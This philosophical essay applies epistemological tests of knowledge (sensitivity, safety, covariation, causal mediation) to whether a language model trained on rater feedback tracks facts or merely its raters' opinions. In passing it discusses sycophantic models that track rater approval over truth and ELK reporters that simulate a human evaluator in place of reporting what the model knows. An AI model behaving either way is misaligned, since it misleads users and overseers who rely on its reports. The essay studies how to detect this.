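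Hawthorne also supposes that Temp reads three degrees on the thermometer and works out that the room is at the square root of nine degrees. The second belief owes more to Temp's abilities than the first, but it would be absurd to say that he knows only the second. Pritchard added the extra condition to guarantee the right direction of fit, but Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* that it doesn't do even that.

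Copying careful raters is more like learning from the friend than like reading Temp's thermometer, because the model's answer depends on the museum's hours, though only through people who have checked them.

### Truths that could not have been otherwise

Unlike the museum's closure on Mondays, the fact that 12 × 13 is 156 could not have been otherwise, so there is no possible world in which to test sensitivity. On the standard semantics, a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true, so every correct answer in arithmetic is sensitive, even a guess. Nozick accepted that his condition could not explain knowledge of necessary truths.

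Sosa's version of safety has the same problem, because nobody can falsely believe that 12 × 13 = 156. In one of Pritchard's examples, a woman called Mathema gets this answer from a broken calculator that produces random numbers, so she plainly doesn't know that 12 × 13 = 156. Pritchard solves the problem by asking what else she might have believed by the same method. In a nearby world the calculator shows 148 and she believes that instead, so her belief is unsafe.

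Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk virtue epistemology*, admits that his earlier work gave only a weak reason for counting errors about other claims against a belief's safety. He had based safety on the idea that the truth of *this* belief should not be a matter of luck. He now bases it on the risk that a person's grounds will lead to error, which can include an error about a different sum.

This wider condition can also apply to a model that has learned arithmetic from its raters. Suppose the raters use a shortcut to multiply numbers in the teens. They write a 1, then the sum of the two final digits, then the product of those digits. For 12 × 13, this gives 1, 5 and 6, or 156. But they forget to carry. For 13 × 14, the final digits add up to 7 and multiply to 12, and the raters write down only the 2, which gives 172. If the model has learned to use the same shortcut, its answers will look like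 this:

| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 13 | 156 | 156 |
| 12 × 14 | 168 | 168 |
| 13 × 14 | 172 | 182 |
| 12 × 17 | 194 | 204 |

The model's answer to 12 × 13 is automatically sensitive, but it is unsafe under the wider condition because the same method gives a false answer to 13 × 14. Rewording the question as 13 × 12 would not expose the problem, because the shortcut gives 156 for that too.

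The result can depend on which questions count as similar. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the shortcut works for eight of the ten products of two numbers from 11 to 14, failing only for 13 × 14 and 14 × 14. For numbers from 11 to 19, it works for only 12 of the 45 products. A tester who stopped at 14 might conclude that the method was nearly sound.

Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, applies the wider condition to any truth that could not easily have been otherwise. Suppose the museum's 200-year-old charter forbids it to open on Mondays, and the model says that every museum is shut on Mondays. Its answer about this museum is safe on Sosa's version but unsafe on the wider one, because the model would give the same answer about museums that open on Mondays.

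The wider version also explains, without relying on adherence, why Nozick's man in the tank doesn't know where he is. On Sosa's version, his belief that he is in the tank is safe, since he is right whenever the operators make him believe it, but on the wider version it is unsafe, because they could easily have given him a false belief instead.

### The sensitivity theorist's replies

Topey argues that sensitivity can apply even to necessary truths. When a person asks whether her belief is true by luck, she should consider every world that she can't rule out a priori as the actual one, and some of those may be impossible. For example, a mathematician unsure whether a conjecture is true can ask whether she would still have believed it if it were false. Hartry Field raised a similar worry about all of mathematics. If we would have had the same mathematical beliefs whatever the mathematical facts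 were, it would be a coincidence if our beliefs were right.

This proposal is hard to apply to a model, because it concerns a person thinking about her own beliefs. It is unclear which worlds a model can't rule out. A tester could use the worlds that he can't rule out himself, but he already knows what 12 × 13 is, so he can rule out any world where the answer is different.

Topey objects that safety doesn't require a belief to respond to the facts. If p is true in all nearby worlds and the person believes p in all of them, her belief is safe even if it has no connection to whether p is true. The museum with the charter is an example. Pritchard's wider condition handles the museum case but not Temp's case.

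Piller argues that safe beliefs don't give us what we want when we try to find something out. We want our beliefs to match the facts the way we want shoes to match our feet, where we leave the feet as they are and try on different shoes. Someone who believes that a person in his department owns a Ford could make this true by buying one himself, but that isn't how people normally find out who owns one. They want the right answer, whatever it is, and Piller thinks they need to be sensitive to the relevant distinctions to get it.

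Safety and sensitivity become more similar once safety also covers a method's answers to other questions. A method that correctly answers many questions with different answers has to respond to the differences between them, which is much of what sensitivity theorists want. Pritchard is even sympathetic to the idea that the two conditions, properly formulated, are met in exactly the same cases.

Sensitivity and safety still seem to give different results for a model that copies the careful raters. The model answers every nearby question about museums correctly, so it passes even the wider version of safety. But the raters have the right hours for all of those museums, so the questions don't show whether the model's answers would match the facts or the raters if the two differed.

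### What counts as close

Closeness has no agreed definition. Williamson doesn't try to define it independently of knowledge. He thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether their belief is safe. He uses safety to describe the structure of knowledge, not to detect knowledge. This may be reasonable in philosophy, but it doesn't help someone testing a model, who can't start by assuming that the model's state tracks the facts.

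Hawthorne considers several ways to define closeness, and the more familiar ones all have problems. If a world is close whenever it has some objective chance of coming about, then beliefs about the future are almost never safe, since physics allows a tiny chance of nearly any disaster. Beliefs about the past become safe too easily, because the past can no longer turn out differently.

Everyday danger is no better as a guide. An optimist believes that the lion in front of him won't attack, and he is right only because somebody has glued it to the ground. He is in no danger of being wrong, yet he doesn't know he is safe. Overall similarity causes a different problem, because tiny physical changes can have strange effects. There may be a world extremely similar to ours in which Ernie's bag never reaches the basement.

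Another option is to rank worlds by how normal they are. Most people think that an ordinary person can rule out being a brain in a vat, while a brain in a vat can't rule out being an ordinary person. Distance can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions, but normality can because one world can be more normal than the other.

Williamson counts a belief as safe only if there is no error in any close case. He rejects the weaker requirement that the risk of error be small because of how we ordinarily talk about safety. If someone is safe from being shot by X, by Y and by everybody else, then she is safe from being shot. That inference fails if "safe" means "at small risk", since small risks add up. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about museums, each with an independent 1% chance of error. If 1% is small enough, every answer is safe, although the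 chance that they are all correct is only about 0.004%. Allowing no error in any close case makes it even more important to say which cases are close.

The most practical reply is for testers to specify the range of cases. For example, they could report that a model's answers stay true for other raters from the same pool, other editions of the guidebook and other museums in the city. Anyone who finds that range too narrow can extend it. But the choice of range may decide the result. A model that copies careful raters passes or fails depending on whether the range includes a misprint that would fool all of them.

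### Knowledge that could easily have been error

Other critics argue that a belief can be knowledge even when it is unsafe. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone who pours a glass of pure water and correctly believes that it is pure. The person next to him has just won a lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass, and he would still have believed the water was pure. His belief could easily have been false, but Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows the water is pure.

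Pritchard disagrees, and thinks people confuse this case with harmless luck, as when an employee happens to overhear two senior colleagues discussing budget cuts. The employee was lucky to be there, but he heard them clearly, so he could not easily have been wrong. The drinker could easily have been wrong, because in his surroundings something that tastes like water might not be water. In his 2015 paper, Pritchard concedes that the drinker's true belief is a real achievement, since nothing actually interfered with it, but he still denies that it is knowledge. *Insensitive and Unsafe Knowledge* takes the opposite side, arguing that philosophers already accept knowledge with imperfect justification, so they should also accept knowledge acquired in an imperfect way.

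Williamson avoids the problem by distinguishing the methods. On his account, drinking pure water and drinking doctored water give a person different grounds for belief, so the world with the toxin doesn't make the drinker's belief unsafe.

The same issue can arise in training. Suppose a model's developers toss a coin to choose between a careful team of raters and a careless one, and get the careful team. The model's answer about the museum is unsafe if the method is "learning from raters", because the careless team could easily have taught it something false, but safe if the method is "learning from these raters". A tourist who uses the model needs to know only about the raters who trained it. The developers also need to know about the coin, especially if they plan to toss it again for their next model.

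## The covariation view: a strong statistical match is enough

On the covariation view, a model's states track the truth if the model seldom represents a falsehood as true and seldom misses a truth, however the match comes about. We only have to ask how often a state matches the facts, so we can apply this test without deciding which possible worlds are close, as sensitivity and safety require.

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, keeps Nozick's two tracking conditions but replaces "would" with conditional probability. Write B(p) for "S believes p" and P(x | y) for the probability of x given y. Then S tracks p if:

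sensitivity: P(not-B(p) | not-p) > s

adherence: P(B(p) | p) > t

The thresholds s and t are both above one half. Whoever is judging S's belief sets them according to how bad each kind of error would be. A tourist who wrongly believes that the museum is shut on Mondays misses a visit, while one who wrongly doubts it walks to a locked door. A school that has to hire a coach would want a higher t than a tourist staying next door. In her 2005 book *Tracking Truth*, Roush set both thresholds at 95%.

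Nozick's version depends on the closest world where p is false, whereas on the covariation view every way p could be false counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose that if the museum weren't shut every Monday, there would be a 90% chance that it opened every Monday and a 10% chance that it opened only on the first Monday of the month. If a model would stop representing the museum as shut every Monday in the first case but not in the second, its sensitivity is 90%, whichever case is closer to the actual world.

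Roush argues that probability is a better guide than similarity to which possibilities matter. Suppose you are looking at a tree. In one possible world, a tiny cosmic ray vaporises the tree and sits in its place, looking just like a tree. In another, landscapers cut the tree down and take it away in a truck. The cosmic-ray world is physically much more similar to ours, but nobody thinks it threatens your knowledge that there is a tree, because it is so improbable. The same reasoning helps with the man who survives a nuclear strike by standing on his head in tin foil, as long as we don't treat the strike as settled.

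Arithmetic still needs separate treatment, because "12 × 13 is not 156" has probability zero, which leaves probabilities conditional on it undefined. For logical truths, Roush looks at how a person's beliefs depend on each other. Someone who knows that q implies p will rarely believe q without believing p, and will rarely give up p while keeping q.

### Errors that build up

Sensitivity in this form still isn't closed under known entailment. The visitor at the zoo is sensitive to whether the animal is a zebra, because the likely alternatives are giraffes and elephants, but she isn't sensitive to whether it is a disguised mule. In 2005 Roush restored closure by adding a clause that says a person also knows whatever she knows to follow from other things she knows.

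Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, objected that this made knowledge too easy. Suppose a card player sees her hand clearly and also has an unrelated true belief that she would hold whatever the evidence. She believes the conjunction of that belief and "I was dealt these five cards". If the conjunction were false, it would almost certainly be because she had different cards, and she would notice. So she tracks the conjunction, and by the added clause she also knows the belief she would have held anyway.

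The clause also lets errors build up. Suppose S has sensitivity s to a premise q, which implies p. Suppose too that she believes p because she believes q, so that if she doesn't believe q, there is a probability z that she doesn't believe p either. If p is false, q must be false as well. The probability that S doesn't believe q is then at least s, and the probability that she therefore doesn't believe p is z. So her sensitivity to p is at least

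s × z.

The guaranteed minimum after m steps is s × z^m. If s and z are both 95%, the minimum is 90% after one step, 86% after two, 81% after three and below 50% after 13.

In 2012 Roush changed the clause so that a person has to track the premises, not just know them, which stops the chain after one step. This also answers Weatherson, because the card player doesn't base her stubborn belief on the conjunction, since she would hold the belief even without it. In *Closure Failure and Scientific Inquiry* (2017), Roush drops the clause and makes tracking both necessary and sufficient for knowledge of empirical facts. Each step of deduction then loses a little sensitivity, which she thinks scientists can accept because they can count the steps.

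The calculation depends on what she calls the No-Freefall Condition. If the conclusion is false, S must be no worse than usual at noticing that the premise is false. The zebra case violates this condition because a disguised mule would stop the visitor from noticing that there was no zebra, so her sensitivity drops from high to zero in a single step.

Such cases can be hard to spot. Astronomers before Copernicus believed that the stars move around the earth, and could infer from this that the earth does not rotate. But if the earth did rotate, the stars would seem to move even if they were still, so the astronomers would not have noticed that their premise was false. Roush points out that it took a new physics to settle the matter.

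### The last domino

The AI researcher Abram Demski reached a similar view while working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In this problem, a neural network called the predictor has learned to predict what a set of sensors will show, and it may encode facts that its users can't see. A second network, the reporter, has to answer questions about those facts by reading the predictor's computation. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Demski proposes defining what the predictor knows by Nozick's conditions, but with conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals.

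His argument uses a row of dominoes. The predictor has seen somebody push the first domino and has information that nothing will interfere with the rest. It therefore predicts that the last domino will fall, and we would naturally say that it knows this. Now suppose somebody intervenes to stop the last domino from falling. The predictor has the same information, so it still predicts a fall. If sensitivity concerns what happens under such an intervention, the predictor fails the sensitivity test, and we have to say that it didn't know what would follow from pushing the first domino.

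Conditional probability gives a different result. Suppose there are 1,000 rows of dominoes, somebody pushes the first domino in 500 of them, and five of those rows stall halfway. The last domino stays up in 505 rows. The predictor didn't predict a fall in the 500 rows where nobody pushed the first domino, so its sensitivity is 500 out of 505, or about 99%.

Demski then combines sensitivity and adherence into a correlation between a fact and the reporter's output that it holds. He argues that a high correlation is necessary and sufficient for us to trust the reporter's answers, but warns that one found in training may not last once the system is in use. Elsewhere, he does use interventions in a proposal for detecting reporters that merely simulate a human evaluator.

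The domino case is a good argument against using interventions to define the predictor's knowledge, but interventions are only one way to understand counterfactuals. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers explain in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) that in a deterministic world, an event could have been different only if something had broken the laws of nature or the starting conditions had been different. An intervention breaks the laws locally, for example by having a hand appear from nowhere to hold up the last domino. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the laws and changes the starting conditions. For example, if the last domino hadn't fallen, nobody would have pushed the first, and the predictor wouldn't have expected a fall. Defenders of sensitivity backtrack in the same way when they say that if Ernie's bag weren't in the basement, he would never have dropped it.

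Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a small numerical model to show how these readings differ. X is random, Y is X plus a random disturbance, and Z is X plus Y plus another random disturbance. X and both disturbances average zero. In the actual case, X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2. We want to know what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3.

| Reading | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: average all cases where Y is 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
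| Intervention: set Y to 3 and leave X alone | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: raise X until Y is 3 | 2 | 4 |

Backtracking can give other answers, because a larger disturbance, rather than X, could have raised Y. But both kinds of counterfactual start from the actual case, where the second disturbance lowered Z by 1. The conditional probability leaves this out and averages over all cases where Y is 3.

Demski's case therefore supports backtracking as much as it supports correlation. The intervention still matters to anyone who expects people to interfere with the dominoes. If people sometimes stop the last domino where the predictor can't see them, the predictor's users need to know that it will still predict a fall.

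### A thousand claims

Raters who start making more mistakes can have the same effect as the hidden hand. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are true, and raters endorse 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. State A, in one model, copies the raters. State B, in another model, relies on other evidence and has the same error rates as the raters, but its errors are independent of theirs.

| | State A | State B |
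|---|---|---|
| True claims it represents as true | 95% | 95% |
| False claims it represents as true | 5% | 5% |
| Correlation with the facts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with rater opinion | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| False claims it represents as true, among those raters endorse | 100% | 5% |
| False claims it represents as true if raters endorse 60% of them | 60% | 5% |

A and B are identical on the first three rows. Both narrowly miss Roush's 2005 threshold of more than 95%, but both would count as tracking the truth if the threshold were 90%.

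The fixed-opinion test takes a true claim that the raters endorse and makes it false, but leaves their endorsement in place. A fails every time because it still represents the claim as true, while B does so only 5% of the time. A state can get all such claims wrong and still meet the 90% threshold, because false claims that raters endorse make up only 5% of all false claims.

These errors matter more if the raters get worse. Suppose a persuasive but careless guidebook leads them to endorse 60% of false claims, and A keeps copying them. A's error rate on false claims rises from 5% to 60%, its correlation with the facts falls to about 0.42, and only 61% of the claims it represents as true are true. B is as accurate as before. Demski's warning about systems in use applies here, but we can't tell from the original correlation of 0.90 which state will become less accurate.

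Roush's No-Freefall Condition does separate the two states. The premise that a claim is true implies the conclusion that it isn't a falsehood the raters endorse. A has a sensitivity of 95% to the premise, but whenever the conclusion is false, A represents the claim as true. Its sensitivity therefore drops to zero in one step of inference, as the zoo visitor's did, while B's stays at 95%.

If a tester doesn't know the facts and uses the raters' opinions as the answer key, A scores 100% and B about 90%, so the state that copies the raters looks better. Roush discusses a driver who makes the same kind of mistake with her fuel gauge. The driver reads the gauge, concludes the tank holds what the gauge shows, and counts this as a case where the gauge was accurate. After many such checks she believes the gauge is reliable, but she would believe this even if it were broken.

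### Widening the set of cases

A defender of the covariation view can reply that the difference between A and B is itself a covariation, over a wider set of cases. We can include the claims that raters judge after reading the careless guidebook, and A's match with the facts gets worse while B's doesn't. Or we can record the raters' opinions alongside the facts and look only at the 500 claims that they endorse, of which 475 are true and 25 false. A represents all 500 as true, so within this group it doesn't vary with the facts at all. B still represents about 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones as true. The fixed-opinion test then becomes another conditional probability:

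P(the state does not represent p as true | p is false and raters endorse p).

This is 0% for A and 95% for B.

The defender can also use Demski's suggestion that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks that event. Because A correlates perfectly with rater opinion and less well with the facts, on this account it means "the raters endorse this" more than "this is true".

The reply works for this example, but anyone who gives it concedes that a strong match isn't enough until we say which cases it has to cover. Roush accepts something close to this. She says that her conditional probabilities are not modal enough by themselves, meaning that they don't yet describe what would happen in other possible situations. They are shorthand for a claim about a set of probability functions that correspond to those situations. Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing her book *Tracking Truth*, argues that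 whatever is wrong with judgements of similarity recurs in a less obvious form when we choose the probabilities. He also asks whose probabilities they are. A tester can answer that they are frequencies in a stated set of claims, but she still has to choose the set.

The wider set may also lack the cases she needs. If the raters had been right about all 1,000 claims, they would have endorsed no false ones, and the probability above would be undefined. Arló-Costa raises the general problem that Roush's conditions stop working when the event being conditioned on has zero probability. Even then, we could still ask the counterfactual question of what A would have represented if the raters had endorsed a falsehood.

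Even a full record of facts, opinions and states may not show what depends on what. Suppose one model's raters look up its answer before giving their own and always agree with it, while another model copies its raters. The two records could be identical. But if a misprint changed the raters' minds, only the copying model would change its answer. This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), for any causal model that fits a set of observed statistics, there is another that fits them equally well but gives different predictions about interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits Bareinboim and colleagues with proving that observations leave interventions and counterfactuals underdetermined in almost all causal models.

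Recent work on backtracking leaves a similar choice open. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that we can move smoothly between allowing and forbidding backtracking by choosing which variables to fix. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a "scope" that specifies which background conditions may change, since unrestricted backtracking can alter conditions unrelated to the supposed change. In the museum example, the tester must decide whether the raters' guidebook is within the scope.

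Roush does have a rule for deciding what to hold fixed. The idea is that when we test sensitivity to p, we should let something vary if p affects it more than it affects p. As Weatherson states the rule, we hold q fixed only if

|P(q | p) − P(q | not-p)| < |P(p | q) − P(p | not-q)|,

and the same holds with not-q in place of q on the left. Let p be one of the 1,000 claims and q the raters' endorsement of it. Raters endorse 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so the left side is 0.90. Of the claims they endorse, 95% are true, and of those they reject, 5% are true, so the right side is also 0.90. Since the two sides are equal, we let rater opinion vary, and A passes at a threshold of 90%. But if the raters endorsed 96% of true claims instead of 95%, the right side would be larger by about 0.0001. We would then have to hold their opinion fixed, and A would fail because its raters had improved.

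## Whether rater opinion should be held fixed while the fact varies

Roush's rule is a poor guide to whether we should hold rater opinion fixed, since a one-point change in the raters' accuracy reversed its result. Nozick's sensitivity condition is simpler because it doesn't hold their opinion fixed. It considers the closest world where the museum opens on Mondays, along with whatever else would be different there. If the raters phone the museum every week, they would have learned that it was open and rewarded "open". A model that only copies them would then have changed its answer, so its state may well be sensitive.

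Nozick's reply to sceptics gives a reason to let rater opinion vary. Intermediate links connect our beliefs to the facts, and sceptics point out that these links could in principle exist without the facts. Nozick replies that such a possibility counts against a belief's sensitivity only if it would or might have come about had the belief been false. If the museum had been open, careful raters would have noticed. A world where it is open and they still believe it is shut is therefore like the sceptic's tank on Alpha Centauri, which is possible but isn't what would have happened. The fixed-opinion test still requires the model to get the right answer in that world.

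### Total and direct effects

The museum's hours can affect a model's state by two routes:

```
                  rater opinion
                ↗               ↘
museum's hours                    model's state
                ↘               ↗
                 pretraining text
```

Each arrow means that a change at its tail can produce a change at its head. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two measures of a cause's effect on an outcome. The total effect is the whole change in the outcome when we alter the cause and let everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change that remains when we hold the intermediate steps fixed.

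Let R(fact) be the opinion that raters would have formed if that had been the fact. With S(fact, opinion) for the resulting state, as before:

total effect: the change from S(shut, R(shut)) to S(open, R(open))

direct effect, with opinion held at r: the change from S(shut, r) to S(open, r)

Ordinary sensitivity depends on the total effect, while the fixed-opinion test measures the direct effect with the raters' opinion, r, set to "shut". This effect is direct only in the sense that it bypasses the raters, since it still passes through the text. Hitchcock (2001) points out in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* that whether a route counts as direct depends on which variables we include.

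Courts already use a test like this. Pearl cites a 1996 ruling on workplace discrimination by an American appeals court. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age and "everything else had been the same". An applicant's sex may have affected her qualifications, which affect her chances of a job, but the court excludes that effect by holding her qualifications fixed.

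Hitchcock uses the same kind of counterfactual to find out which causal route produced an outcome. A trainee assassin shoots his victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if he loses his nerve. The victim would have died even if the trainee hadn't fired. But if the trainee hadn't fired, and we hold fixed that the supervisor didn't either, the victim would have lived. Hitchcock thinks this is why we count the trainee's shot as the cause. Nozick's grandmother example is similar. Her family would have lied to her if her grandson had been ill, but if we hold fixed that they don't lie, she would have seen that he was ill. Holding an intermediate step fixed can therefore help a belief pass the test as well as make it fail.

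The result can also depend on which rater opinion we hold fixed. Suppose the pretraining text leads a model to give "shut" 90% probability if the museum is shut, and "open" 80% if it is open. In 88 of 100 comparisons, raters then choose the answer they believe, and training pushes the model as strongly as in the earlier examples.

| The museum on Mondays | What raters believe | Final probability of "open" | Model's answer |
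|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Shut | 1.5% | "Shut" |
| Shut | Open | 44.9% | "Shut" |
| Open | Shut | 35.3% | "Shut" |
| Open | Open | 96.7% | "Open" |

If the raters are careful, opening the museum changes the model's answer, so the model passes the ordinary test. If the raters still believe that the museum is shut, the answer stays "shut" and the model fails the fixed-opinion test. But if they believe throughout that it is open, the answer does depend on the museum's hours.

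Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is given a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. If we hold his aspirin at the level he takes without the drug, which is zero, the drug does nothing. Pearl calls this effect natural because we leave the intermediate step as it would have been without the drug. If we give him aspirin whether or not he gets the drug, the drug works, and Pearl calls this effect controlled because we choose the aspirin level. The fixed-opinion test leaves the raters with the belief they actually have, so a tester who wants to know the fact's effect under both beliefs should also try the other belief.

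A tester should also look at the probabilities, if they are available. In the fixed-opinion test, changing the museum's hours raised the probability of "open" from 1.5% to 35.3%, which someone who saw only the answers would have missed. A tester can't work out the raters' share of the effect by subtraction, because the separate effects don't add up to the combined one. Changing only the museum's hours adds about 34 percentage points and changing only the raters' opinion adds about 43, but changing both adds 95, more than the sum of the two.

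### The pupil and the teacher

A pupil learns from a reliable teacher that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If the capital had been Melbourne, she would have taught him that instead. But if she had still said Canberra, he would have believed her. He therefore fails a test that varies the capital while holding the teacher's word fixed, even though he surely knows what the capital is.

If knowledge required passing such a test, we would know very little. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the geography of the world for ourselves, and we rely on other people's word for such things.

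Philosophers disagree about what makes testimony a source of knowledge, but none of the three usual proposals that Graham sets out requires the hearer's belief to change when the fact changes and what the speaker says stays the same. On the first, the hearer knows if the speaker, or someone earlier in the chain, knows. On the second, the hearer knows if the speaker's assertion is safe or sensitive. On the third, the hearer knows if their own belief has a safe basis.

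Barrington gives a more general reason to object. If we describe the grandmother's method as "watching her grandson run about", then to test her belief that he is well, we have to imagine him ill but still running about, and she can't tell the difference. No belief is ever sensitive if we describe methods that narrowly, because we hold fixed the evidence that was supposed to vary. The fixed-opinion test makes the same mistake with a model whose only evidence is what its raters think.

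These objections show that knowledge can't require passing the fixed-opinion test. They still allow a weaker requirement, that the *teacher* would have said something else if the fact had been different. Fred Dretske's account has this form. As Nozick describes it, Dretske links the evidence to the fact, and links the belief to the fact through the evidence.

Stories about the boy who cried wolf help show what we should require of a speaker. Smith (2016), in *Challenges and Suggestions for a Social Account of Testimonial Sensitivity*, discusses two that come from Graham. In one, the boy tosses a coin to decide whether to cry wolf and happens to do so on a day when there is a wolf, so a villager who believes him is right by luck. In the other, the sight of a real wolf shocks a habitual liar into honesty just before he cries out. Graham thinks that here the villager knows there is a wolf. Smith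 disagrees, because without the wolf nothing would have reformed the boy, and he would have cried wolf anyway. She thinks the villager comes closer to knowledge if the boy reformed earlier, after hearing how a village ignored a girl who cried wolf too often.

A model can learn the museum's hours from raters who would have noticed if the hours had changed, even if it would also have learned those raters' mistakes. Raters who guess the hours don't provide the same evidence, because they are right only by luck.

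### What the direct effect is for

Someone deciding whether to trust the model's answer about the museum needs to know the total effect. A developer who plans to hire different raters, or to use the model on questions its raters get wrong, also needs to know the direct effect.

Pearl illustrates the same division with a birth-control pill that researchers suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill prevents some by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, which varies with marriage and other circumstances. Its direct effect is a stable biological relationship, so researchers can apply what they learn in one population to another. Similarly, if careless raters replace careful ones, the total effect of the museum's hours on newly trained models may disappear. The direct effect is more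 likely to remain, though the table shows that it too can vary with what raters believe.

This also answers the objection about the pupil. To test whether he can correct his teacher, an examiner has to ask a question that the teacher got wrong. A pupil who fails that question may still know other facts, such as the capital of Australia.

Careful raters make it harder to find out whether a state tracks the facts or the raters' opinions. Smith argues that the more reliable a speaker is in general, the less a listener will question a particular claim she makes, and the more easily she could mislead him. Something similar may happen in training. If the raters are always right, a state that tracks their opinions earns as much reward as one that tracks the facts, so training doesn't favour a state that would depart from the raters if they were wrong.

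### Tracking the wrong target

The comparison with a teacher is generous to raters. A teacher tells the pupil what she believes, while raters choose between answers, possibly for reasons unrelated to truth. If they reward agreement, deference or confident presentation, they can cause the target mismatch that Reynolds describes, in which a sycophantic model "accurately tracks the wrong target".

Reynolds argues that feedback can correct a model towards the truth only if the raters' judgement draws on something that responds to the facts, such as records, tool results or the outcomes of actions. He predicts that any gains in accuracy will be concentrated where raters have such evidence. A tester could check this by comparing the model's gains on museums whose opening hours the raters looked up with its gains on museums where they judged answers by how confident they sounded.

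A belief can pass the ordinary sensitivity test without being knowledge. Barrington imagines a president who has lost his memory and reads an accurate article about how well he governed. He believes it purely because it flatters him. The easiest way to make the article inaccurate is to have it call him a bad president, and then he wouldn't have believed it. His belief is therefore sensitive, and it also meets the adherence condition, but he plainly doesn't know that the article is accurate. To show this, we have to keep the article flattering and change his record in office, so that he would believe a falsehood.

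The fixed-opinion test does the same for a model, since it keeps the raters' approval and changes the fact.

### Why two sensitive links may not make a sensitive chain

A tester might hope to establish even the total effect in steps. If the museum had been open, the raters would have believed it was open, and if they had believed that, the model would have answered "open". It seems to follow that if the museum had been open, the model would have answered "open".

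This inference isn't valid in general, because counterfactuals are not transitive on the standard account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about J. Edgar Hoover, the patriotic head of the FBI. If he had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. But if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a patriotic Russian, not a traitor. The second claim is about the closest worlds where he is a communist, and in those he is still an American.

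The museum example can have the same structure. Suppose the museum would not have opened on Mondays without a lawsuit over its hours. The raters would have followed the news and believed it was open, but the developers discard ratings on anything before the courts, so the model would still have answered "shut". Now suppose the raters had come to believe that the museum was open. Most likely they would have misheard a phone call and there would have been no lawsuit, so the developers would have kept the ratings and the model would have answered "open". Opening the museum would therefore have changed the raters' opinion, and a change in their opinion would have changed the model's answer, but opening the museum would not have changed the answer.

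A model's answer can also fail to depend on the fact because the fact doesn't affect the raters enough. In one of Hitchcock's examples, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the button that sets off his bomb with his left. The bite affects how he pushes the button, and pushing it causes the explosion, but the bite doesn't cause the explosion. Suppose opening the museum would only have made the raters less sure, so that they chose "shut" 60 times in 100 instead of 88. A pretrained model that started at 60% for "shut" would have ended at about 69% instead of 92%, and would still have answered "shut". The museum's hours affect the ratings, and a large enough change in the ratings would have changed the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the hours.

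Some philosophers hold that transitive inferences with counterfactuals are always valid. It sounds reasonable, for example, to say that if the switch were up, the light would be on, and if the light were on, I could see, so if the switch were up, I could see. On this view, the Hoover example only seems to break the rule because we change which possibilities we have in mind halfway through. The advice to a tester is much the same whether or not transitivity fails. She should check the second link in the same circumstances as the first, by asking what the model would have answered if the museum had been open *and* the raters had believed it was open.

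### Facts that reach the model through text

A model whose raters are wrong about the museum's hours may still have learned the correct hours from pretraining text. Visitors, journalists and museum staff write about the hours, and their accounts need not depend on what the raters believe. Reynolds notes that even a model trained on text alone inherits eyewitness reports, explanations that teachers corrected, institutional records and descriptions shaped by instruments.

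Reynolds gives the example of a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's outputs changed. This is an unusually favourable case because the sequence of moves determines the position of the pieces. Reynolds expects such representations to be weaker where the text leaves out the relevant facts. For example, a village museum's hours may not appear on any page, even if a famous museum's appear on thousands.

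The text route could make an internal state pass the fixed-opinion test while the model's report fails it. In the table's example, training on mistaken ratings changes the pretrained model's report from "open" to "shut". The raters score only the report, so a probe might still decode "open" from the activations.

A state that passes by this route still depends on human opinion, because it depends on what the writers believed. We could hold their opinions fixed as well, but for a model without tools that would hold fixed nearly all its evidence, which is the mistake Barrington warns against. The raters' opinion in particular is worth holding fixed because preference training adds their influence, and developers can change it.

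### What a tester would need to know about the routes

The diagram leaves out the possibility that the guidebook on the raters' desks is also in the pretraining text, so the raters and the model could agree because both relied on it. If the guidebook is wrong, the text may be no better than the raters. Reynolds suggests measuring whether one source is an independent check on another by counting how often it repeats the other's errors. Here a tester would take the museums whose hours the raters have wrong and see how often the text has them wrong too. If it nearly always does, the text route will rarely correct the raters.

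She would also need to know how strongly preference training pushed against the text. If raters choose "shut" 88 times in 100 and training pushes as hard as in the earlier examples, the model answers "open" only if the pretrained probability of "open" was above 88%. If training pushes twice as hard, doubling the weight on the reward model's scores, that probability has to be above about 98%, so the same evidence in the text can be enough to produce "open" after one training run but not after another.

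Records of facts, opinions and answers usually won't settle these questions by themselves. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions that Pearl made to estimate natural effects from such data. The first three are that, after accounting for measured background factors, nothing else influences both the museum's hours and the answer, both the hours and the raters' opinion, or both that opinion and the answer. The fourth is that the state that would result from given hours and a given opinion is independent of what the raters would have believed if the hours had been different. If the raters' opinion and the answer both draw on a guidebook that the tester hasn't measured, the third assumption fails, and the raters could seem more influential than they are.

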